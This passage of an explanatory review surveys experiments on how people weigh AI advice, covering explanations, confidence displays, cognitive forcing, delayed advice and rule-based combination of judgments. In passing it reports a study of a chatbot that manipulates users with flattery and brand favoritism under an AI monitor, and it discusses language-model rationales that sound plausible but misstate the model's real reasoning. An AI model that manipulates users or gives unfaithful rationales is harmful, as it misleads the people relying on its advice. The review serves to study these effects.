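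| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 88% | 57% |
| Wrong advice followed | 79% | 72% |

Participants followed most of the wrong advice at both levels. Across all eight applications, they followed 77% of wrong recommendations and 69% of right ones, probably because the applications that misled the AI also misled people. They were right 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

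The experiment deliberately made confidence a poor guide to accuracy. The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants who relied more on high confidence were following a usually sensible rule and could not have known it would fail here. The effect of the displayed number is also uncertain, because participants never saw the same application with a different confidence level, and the high-confidence applications may have looked more clear-cut.

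People also have to understand how the system displays uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need, and one version showed a shaded band around each forecast, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty.

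Participants often misread the bands. When asked on which days the forecast was most or least certain, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with at least 0.68 on the other questions about the forecasts. The bands also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but people who can't read the bands won't know on which days to be careful.

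The format in which an AI presents its uncertainty may matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately and were less influenced by confirmation bias when it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency ("wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this").

### Where people look

The same hospital study tested short reasons for the AI's advice. Participants saw six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and accepted or declined each one. They did this once with reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. Glasses that tracked their eyes recorded where they looked:

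| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice and reasons (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Attention moved from the plan to the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. This is good if the reasons make checking easier, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes. But "reduction of overstaffing" only names the purpose of a change. The manager still has to look at the plan to find out whether the ward has too many nurses that day. People who look at it less may be accepting a plausible phrase without checking whether it is true.

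The data don't show which of these happened. The version with reasons had more text, which would draw participants' eyes to it in any case. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed, but participants might have accepted more good ones and fewer bad ones. To detect that, the researchers would have had to classify each suggestion as good or bad. With only 16 participants, they could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

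### Did the experiments measure the biases?

Few of these experiments can show that an explanation corrected a particular bias, because most measured only overall accuracy or how often people followed wrong advice. The maze experiments show that people can be led to catch more of the AI's errors, but people could have been missing those errors because they were saving effort, trusted the AI too much or couldn't find the path.

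The experiments that examined a specific bias gave mixed results. Bauer and colleagues found that people showed confirmation bias in how they responded to explanations. In the hiring experiment, explanations seem to have reversed a gender bias instead of removing it. Cao's study had the clearest success, but it tested a way of expressing uncertainty, not reasons for a prediction.

None of these studies tested whether explanations reduce correlation neglect, although explanations seem well suited to correcting it. The surveyor counted the same inspection twice because they didn't know that the AI's recommendation was based only on their own notes. An explanation that showed the AI's sources would have told them this.

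A good experiment would include cases in which the AI repeats the surveyor's evidence and cases in which it has made its own inspection. With the numbers from the earlier example, the estimates would be:

| | AI repeats the surveyor's evidence | AI has its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 1 | 4/3 |
| Surveyor treats both reports as independent | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Surveyor gives the AI half weight in both cases | 1.2 | 1.2 |
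| Surveyor understands where the evidence came from | 1 | 4/3 |

Suspicion alone helps only when the AI's evidence overlaps with the surveyor's own. To correct the bias, an explanation has to change the surveyor's answer in those cases and leave it unchanged in others.

### When do explanations help?

The strongest positive results come from the maze tasks, where three conditions held: the task was laborious to do alone, the explanation was quick to check against the maze, and the AI's mistakes were visible in the explanation. The clear benefit disappeared when the researchers made the maze small, so that it was less work to solve alone, or wrote the path in words, so that the explanation was slower to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study in which some explanations helped people detect errors in an AI's answers to open-ended questions, which are also laborious to answer alone.

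Some real tasks meet these conditions. If an AI flags an unpaid invoice and highlights the missing payment in the accounts, an auditor can check that line much faster than the whole ledger. A radiologist can look at the part of a scan that an AI has marked, although this won't reveal a tumor that the AI missed elsewhere.

A list of weighted factors usually doesn't meet these conditions. A lender who sees that an applicant's income counted strongly in favor of a loan can check the income, but not whether it deserved that much weight. The list may still help people notice a factor that was left out. The flat owner can see that the local festival is missing without judging the website's figures for the balcony or the station.

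## Do explanations written by language models correct them?

People given a list of weighted factors have to work out what the numbers mean for their case. A language model can explain this for them in ordinary prose. Instead of "parking: −$20", the flat owner might read, "Guests with cars tend to avoid flats without parking, so a lower price should bring more bookings." This is easier to understand, but not necessarily more useful for judging whether $130 is the right price.

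### How a rationale differs from a display of factors

Software usually calculates weighted factors by altering or removing a model's inputs and measuring how the prediction changes. The result is approximate, but it depends on what the model did. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so the rationale may not describe how the model arrived at its recommendation.

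In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model made its decision, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them reach a goal, such as deciding accurately. Suppose a website sets its price from the postcode alone, and a language model then adds the sentence about parking. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It may still be useful, because the flat may have no parking and guests may care about that. But if the owner wants to know whether the website marks down certain neighborhoods, the same sentence is harmful, because it gives a plausible reason that hides the role of the postcode.

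Developers can also have a language model turn weighted factors into prose, which ties the text more closely to the prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues that tested this approach. People found the prose more convincing than the factors alone in 93% of cases. The prose tended to improve their understanding of the model's reasoning, but it did not change whether their decisions agreed with the AI's.

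### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues used its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge to test written rationales on real proposals. The 228 evaluators decided which of 48 proposals should advance to the next stage. The researchers counted 72 of the evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it.

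The evaluators made 3,002 decisions under three conditions: without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or with such a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers assigned the conditions and proposals at random.

In the first version of the paper, from 2024, evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or rejecting it on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. This held equally for experts and the other evaluators.

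Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of that version, described the rationales as particularly effective for subjective criteria. But they had only been effective at getting people to comply. Whether that is good depends on whether the decisions improved, and here the researchers' conclusions have changed:

| Version | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
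|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Better decisions than without AI | Better decisions than without AI, but no better than with the recommendation only |
| 2026 | Better decisions than without AI | No improvement in decision quality, and many more good proposals rejected |

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 2025 row. It reported that AI made evaluators 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject, and found signs that rationales led people to turn down promising but unconventional ideas. The newest conclusions are from Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The reported effect of a rationale has therefore gone from adding nothing to cancelling the benefit of the recommendation it accompanied.

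Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by a technology consultancy, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, with or without rationales. Evaluators who never saw its recommendations matched them 54% of the time. The rationales seem mainly to have changed which recommendations people followed, making them more likely to follow a recommendation to reject. Evaluators let through fewer weak proposals but turned down more good ones.

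Overall accuracy can stay the same despite such a shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators who see only the recommendation wrongly reject 10 proposals out of 100 and wrongly pass 15, while those who also see a rationale wrongly reject 18 and wrongly pass 7. Both groups judge 75 proposals correctly. But a later round can still weed out a weak proposal that passed, while nobody looks again at a rejected one. If losing a good proposal is three times as bad as passing a weak one, the weighted error total is 45 without the rationale and 61 with it. In fraud detection, where it may be worse to let a suspicious case through, the same shift could be an improvement.

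The researchers link the pull towards rejection to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. The task may also contribute, because a single serious fault can justify rejecting a proposal. This may also help explain why the investment experts followed an AI's "no" more than its "yes".

In the newest version, the researchers conclude that people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal, and so made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person rejects a wrong recommendation. Mouse-tracking data in the 2024 version fit this account. When GPT-4 advised rejection on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override that advice, particularly if they had a rationale. However, evaluators chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the advice may have looked harder for grounds to reject it.

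"Good" here means a panel of four human experts thought a proposal should advance. Nobody knows which of the 48 would have succeeded, and a panel can misjudge an unconventional idea too.

### More right decisions without better error detection

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a clearer standard for correct answers. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, and three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. Participants saw photos, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the listings. Half also saw written explanations.

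| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions (calculated from the rows above) | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Mishra and colleagues report that explanations significantly improved "appropriate reliance", which they measured as the share of right decisions. That share also rises when people follow a mostly accurate AI more often, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

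Participants followed correct advice more often, which raised accuracy by 0.75 × 4.7 = 3.5 percentage points. They also overrode wrong advice less often, which lowered accuracy by 0.25 × 2.3 = 0.6 points, leaving a net gain of 2.9. Each point of the first change counts three times as much as a point of the second because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at the car would have caught none of the AI's errors but still been right 75% of the time, more often than any group in the experiment.

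The small fall in overriding could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515), and the true effect could also be a small rise. Mishra and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the effects of explanations on following correct advice and following wrong advice. The gain was still real because these participants were too sceptical, overriding correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%.

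The experiment also tested a different kind of openness. Some participants saw how GPT-5.1 had judged the price from the photos alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| The two verdicts agreed: correct advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| The two verdicts agreed: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
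| The two verdicts differed: correct advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| The two verdicts differed: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation and ignored disagreement. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which made agreement uninformative. Participants could not have known this, and agreement between two appraisers is normally evidence that they are right. But both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Anyone who treated them as independent was neglecting this correlation, and the display made that easier to do.

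The written explanations didn't help with disagreement, perhaps because each covered only its own evidence. One described the paintwork and another the mileage, but neither explained why the two led to different conclusions.

### Does the text have to be persuasive?

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasively GPT-4o's explanations were written. They asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o did the same tasks and was right about 70% of the time. The researchers told it to give its prediction first and then explain it, so the explanation can't have contributed to the prediction. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

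The neutral rationale made people follow the AI significantly more often. Extreme persuasion did not increase this effect. People took longer to decide when they saw it, and may have found it unconvincing. None of the rationales clearly changed accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as their acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more.

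The harm is easier to see when readers know little about the subject. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. When the AI was right, advice with a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% without it. On these figures, explained advice would benefit lay people only if the AI were right more than about 61% of the time.

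The physicians were harder to mislead than lay people. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance, but with explanations their confidence better predicted whether they were right. They could compare the text with what they knew about skin disease, while lay people often had to trust a description of an ambiguous mark.

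### Shapes and arguments

The effect of an explanation depends on the task as well as the reader. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations on visual puzzles and verbal arguments. In the puzzles, participants chose the missing panel that completed the pattern in a grid of shapes.

In a first study, 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

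In a second study, 100 people solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of them. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced with the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation and 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer.

The revised paper is cautious about this result, which appears to strongly favor probabilities over written explanations. The differences in error recovery among the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and these groups did not differ significantly in accuracy either. The comparison is also weaker because each group had only 20 people, and because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the probabilities came from a different, specialized model.

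Probabilities also help people who reject the AI's choice find another answer, which prose may not do. With eight possible answers, they still have seven to choose from. If a display gives 40% to the AI's choice and 35% to another answer, they can consider that one next.

The results for verbal arguments were very different. In a third study, 80 people answered ten logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six:

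| | Correct advice followed | Error recovery | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations seem to have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People who saw the explanations followed more correct advice and corrected more of the AI's errors. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%.

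The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically clear. The evidence on error recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for recovery and accuracy, one of which is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The probabilities were of little use in this task because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single form of support is always best and that the form should fit the task. They suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but that readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But the two studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, so we can't conclude from them that the type of task made the difference.

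Bansal's earlier experiment, which used questions from the same admission test, is a reason for caution because explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and these had much less effect than the new ones written by ChatGPT-5. The quality of an explanation may therefore matter as much as whether it is in words.

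### Do people read the reasons?

An explanation can expose an error only if someone reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) varied the format of an explanation while keeping its content the same. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. Three groups saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward the suggestion. One group saw this as colored highlighting in the table, one as a bar chart and one as text. A fourth group saw no explanation.

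Other things being equal, participants spent about four times as long on the AI's suggestion with a text explanation as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart, and 1.9 times as long with the highlighting. Text takes longer to read, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean more scrutiny.

The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the clearly wrong option. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and participants generally spent only about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that disagreed.

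Skipping the rationale when they already agree with the AI saves people time, and it did little harm here. Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's own 73%. But it means that people are least likely to read the rationale when they and the AI have made the same mistake, which is when seeing a flaw in the reasoning would help most.

### When is a good reason evidence?

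In a fact-checking study led by Warren and included in Sun's thesis, people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims with the help of evidence and written explanations. Readers who noticed faulty reasoning in an explanation took it as a sign that the verdict might be wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite another experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on the AI specifically when its answer was wrong.

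Bayes' rule shows what this depends on. A convincing rationale is evidence for a recommendation only if the AI produces convincing rationales more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and compare two readers:

| | Reader who can't spot the flaws | Reader who often can |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations with a rationale that convinces the reader | 90% | 90% |
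| Wrong recommendations with a rationale that convinces the reader | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the AI is right, after a convincing rationale | 75% | 90% |
| Chance that the AI is right, after an unconvincing rationale | 75% | 30% |

If a rationale doesn't help readers judge whether the AI is right, they should ignore it, even if it sounds sensible. Any confidence it gives them is unjustified. If the quality of the rationale does help them judge, they should trust the AI more after a good one and, in a yes-or-no decision, override it after a bad one. Fluent language models make the first situation more common because they can write good-sounding rationales for wrong answers.

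Which column a reader is in depends partly on what they know, as the physicians and lay people showed, and also on whether the reason given is enough to establish the answer. A logic problem includes everything needed to solve it, so a reader can test whether the conclusion follows, and a flaw in the argument means the answer is flawed too. The same may be true of a rationale that quotes the contract clause on which a claim depends, provided the reader looks it up and no other clause changes its meaning.

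If a language model calls a used car overpriced and cites its high mileage and scratched paint, a reader may confirm both facts and still be misled, because the seller may already have lowered the price for them. Had the model called the price reasonable, it could have cited equally true facts, such as the new tires and the single previous owner.

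## Which other remedies have been tested?

Explanations add information, but people still choose whether to read them and how much weight to give the advice. Researchers have also tried changing the decision procedure. Some changes make people think before they accept a recommendation, and others alter when or whether the recommendation appears. The most radical change is to hide the advice and combine people's judgment with the AI's by a fixed rule.

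### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think about the case. Doctors already used such steps, for example a required pause to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely assess each explanation.

Their 199 online participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose a swap themselves before seeing it. The three forcing designs did not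 differ significantly, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have made them reject some good advice too. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

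Forcing still helped people tell right advice from wrong, because it reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and of right advice by only about 5. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the right advice people rejected cancelled most of the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort, but the evidence for a difference is weak. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these participants who found the right swap from 2% to 11%. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points). Cau and Spano found that need for cognition made no difference to accuracy in their loan experiment, although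 they tested explanations, not forcing.

Forcing designs take time, and people may not tolerate them. Participants rated them as more complex. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a warning that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even if it improves their decisions.

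Later experiments have not shown a consistent benefit. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, so they would have to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more, possibly because hiding part of an explanation makes the answer harder to check.

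*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on writing tasks. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Participants who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who had to imagine changing a key step accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from participants who answered no forcing questions.

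In another analysis in the same paper, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions, which contradicts the raw figures. The difference between faulty and error-free drafts is also reversed in that analysis, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

Forcing also showed no sign of helping against a manipulative chatbot. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and favoring a brand. When a second AI monitored the conversation and displayed warnings, people went along with 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without any protection. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the reduction was no longer statistically detectable. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate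 benefit.

### Changing when and how advice appears

If people anchor on the AI's answer because they see it too early, showing it later should help. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) that reduced anchoring by delaying the advice. But reducing anchoring improves decisions only if people were relying on the AI too much.

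Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, compared early and late advice. Participants judged whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the advice with every pair of photos or had to press a key to see it. When they had to request it, they did so for only 26.5% of the pairs. They followed requested advice more readily than automatic advice, but missed good advice they hadn't requested. Overall accuracy was about the same.

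In another experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the advice visible from the start. For other pairs they answered first, and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions:

| | Advice visible from the start | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong after seeing the AI's wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
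| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | – | 1.92% |
| Right | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues report that late advice reduced both overreliance and underreliance. But their figure for overreliance leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI and therefore never saw its advice. When these people are included, errors on pairs that the AI got wrong rose from 2.12% to 2.82% of all decisions. Late advice therefore helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, whereas a cure for anchoring should reduce errors when the AI is wrong. The size of the harm is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only about three pairs per participant in each condition. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

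When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right and only 16% of the time when it was wrong. Late advice may therefore suit tasks where people can easily recheck the evidence, as with two photos on a screen.

The form of the advice can matter as well as its timing. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended an action, they sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the same kind of AI only flagged a feature of the case.

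Forcing did less well on a similar task. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. Flags may have worked because they didn't tell people what to do. But if people just pay less attention to flags than to recommendations, flags would also weaken the influence of a good AI.

### Telling people how good the AI is

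People who don't know how accurate an AI is can't know how much to rely on it. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants followed an AI more when they were told it was more accurate, although its real accuracy was the same. So people use accuracy figures and can be misled by false ones, and even a true figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

An accuracy figure is more directly useful for choosing between AIs. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which some AIs were of low quality. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AIs. Each AI had an accuracy score and a data quality score, the latter representing how well it would cope with new cases. Participants saw neither score (no disclosure), only the accuracy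 score (partial disclosure) or both (full disclosure).

The researchers compared participants' choices with those of someone who follows Bayes' rule. An invented example shows what this standard requires. Suppose good AIs are right 90% of the time and bad ones 50%, and the accuracy score exposes three-quarters of the bad ones. Someone who avoids those and picks at random from the rest can expect these results:

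| | Chance of a right answer without scores | Chance of a right answer with accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 10 AIs are bad | 74% | 84% |
| 8 of the 10 AIs are bad | 58% | 70% |

A person who is right 65% of the time when working alone should delegate in every case except when eight AIs are bad and there are no scores.

In the experiment, participants who saw no accuracy scores delegated too little when bad AIs were rare and too much when they were common. Showing the scores did not change how often participants delegated, but it helped them avoid bad AIs. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad AIs, although it shrank when most of the AIs were bad.

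Participants still delegated too little under full disclosure, which Erlei and colleagues tested only in the market with the most bad AIs. They could identify AIs that were right 90% of the time, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to them. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating. The researchers suggest that risk aversion may be one reason they didn't delegate more.

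Someone also has to check the scores, because companies have an incentive to publish only favorable ones. Since participants handed over the whole decision, the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would help people weigh a recommendation against their own judgment.

### Giving advice only where it helps

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that developers should design recommendation algorithms for the decisions people will actually make, rather than as if people would follow all the advice, as developers usually do. The outcome of giving advice is what would happen if people followed all of it, plus whatever they gain or lose by departing from it. An algorithm that makes better decisions than another on its own can therefore lead to worse decisions when people use it for advice.

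Suppose a manager assesses equal numbers of applicants from a familiar profession and an unfamiliar one. When the manager gets advice, they adopt the algorithm's answer in 80% of cases, without being able to tell when it is right:

| Share of right decisions | Familiar profession | Unfamiliar profession | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Algorithm alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
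| Manager with advice on everyone | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| Manager with advice only on the unfamiliar profession | 90% | 76% | 83% |

Giving the manager advice on everyone improves the manager's decisions on average, but they are still worse than the algorithm's. Withholding advice on people in the profession the manager is familiar with makes the manager's decisions better than the algorithm's, even though the manager's ability to judge advice hasn't improved.

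McLaughlin and Spiess tested the approach in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Different participants received recommendations from different algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Those who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

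This remedy needs more data than the others. A company has to know where its managers go wrong without advice, which usually requires records of unaided decisions and their outcomes. It also has to predict when managers will follow a recommendation. If it gets this wrong, it may withhold advice from the people who need it. People may also misread the absence of advice. A doctor who is used to warnings may think that a patient is healthy because no warning appeared, when the software has only left the case to the doctor's judgment.

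### Combining judgments without showing advice

A company can avoid the problem of how people weigh advice by not showing it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

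For example, a dermatologist looks at a picture of a mole and says it is harmless, but the AI classifies it as cancer. A second dermatologist, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, also says it is cancer, so the final answer is cancer. If the first dermatologist had been given the AI's answer as advice, they might have stuck to their own diagnosis.

Suppose each dermatologist is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 moles:

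| First dermatologist | AI | Moles | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 98 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 168 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 826 |

The rule is right 82.6% of the time, more often than a dermatologist or the AI alone. But if the dermatologists were right only 60% of the time, the rule would be right 74.4% of the time, and the clinic would do better to use the AI alone. The rule beats an AI that is right 80% of the time only if the dermatologists are right more than two-thirds of the time.

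Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The rule was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain was 8 points when the first person was in the least accurate third and 1.9 points when they were in the most accurate third.

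The difference came from how the two methods settled disagreements:

| | Right answers when the person sees the advice | Right answers when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI disagreed and was right (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI disagreed and was wrong (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether they or the AI was right. A second person, who had no answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often. This gained about 8 right answers per 100 cases when the AI was right, and lost about 4 when it was wrong.

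The rule separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than people with advice did. Second judges sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. For people with advice, the gap was 14 points (34% and 20%). Most of the gain therefore came from accepting more of the AI's answers, which helps only if the AI is usually right when it disagrees.

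Four of the datasets also included explained advice, in 16 versions. The rule was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two, and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time. A second judge who is almost guessing can't settle a disagreement reliably, so ordinary advice is better for such tasks. Ordinary advice was also better, by 1 to 3.3 points, when the second judge came from the least accurate third.

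Advice may also be better than voting when only one person has an important piece of information. If the flat owner wanted to charge extra during the local festival, the website's recommendation and a second person who hadn't heard of the festival would outvote the owner, the only one who knows why the price should be higher.

The rule's main drawback is that it required a second judge in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Advice needs only one person, so a fairer comparison would also give people with advice a second opinion in the same share of cases. Berger and colleagues calculated their results from decisions that people had already made, so the results don't show how people would behave under the rule. A second judge would know that the case was disputed, and a first judge might take less care because someone else could correct their mistakes.

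### Which biases did these experiments test?

Like the experiments on explanations, few of these tested a particular bias:

| Remedy | Tested on a named bias? |
|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Mostly on overreliance and accuracy |
| Delay before the advice | Yes, it reduced anchoring |
| Advice only after disagreement | No, only on reliance, accuracy and confidence |
| Flags instead of recommendations | On racial and religious bias that came from the AI |
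| Disclosure of accuracy | On departures from Bayes' rule, but not on a particular bias |
| Selective recommendations | No, only on the quality of decisions |
| Independent judgments combined by rule | No, only on accuracy |

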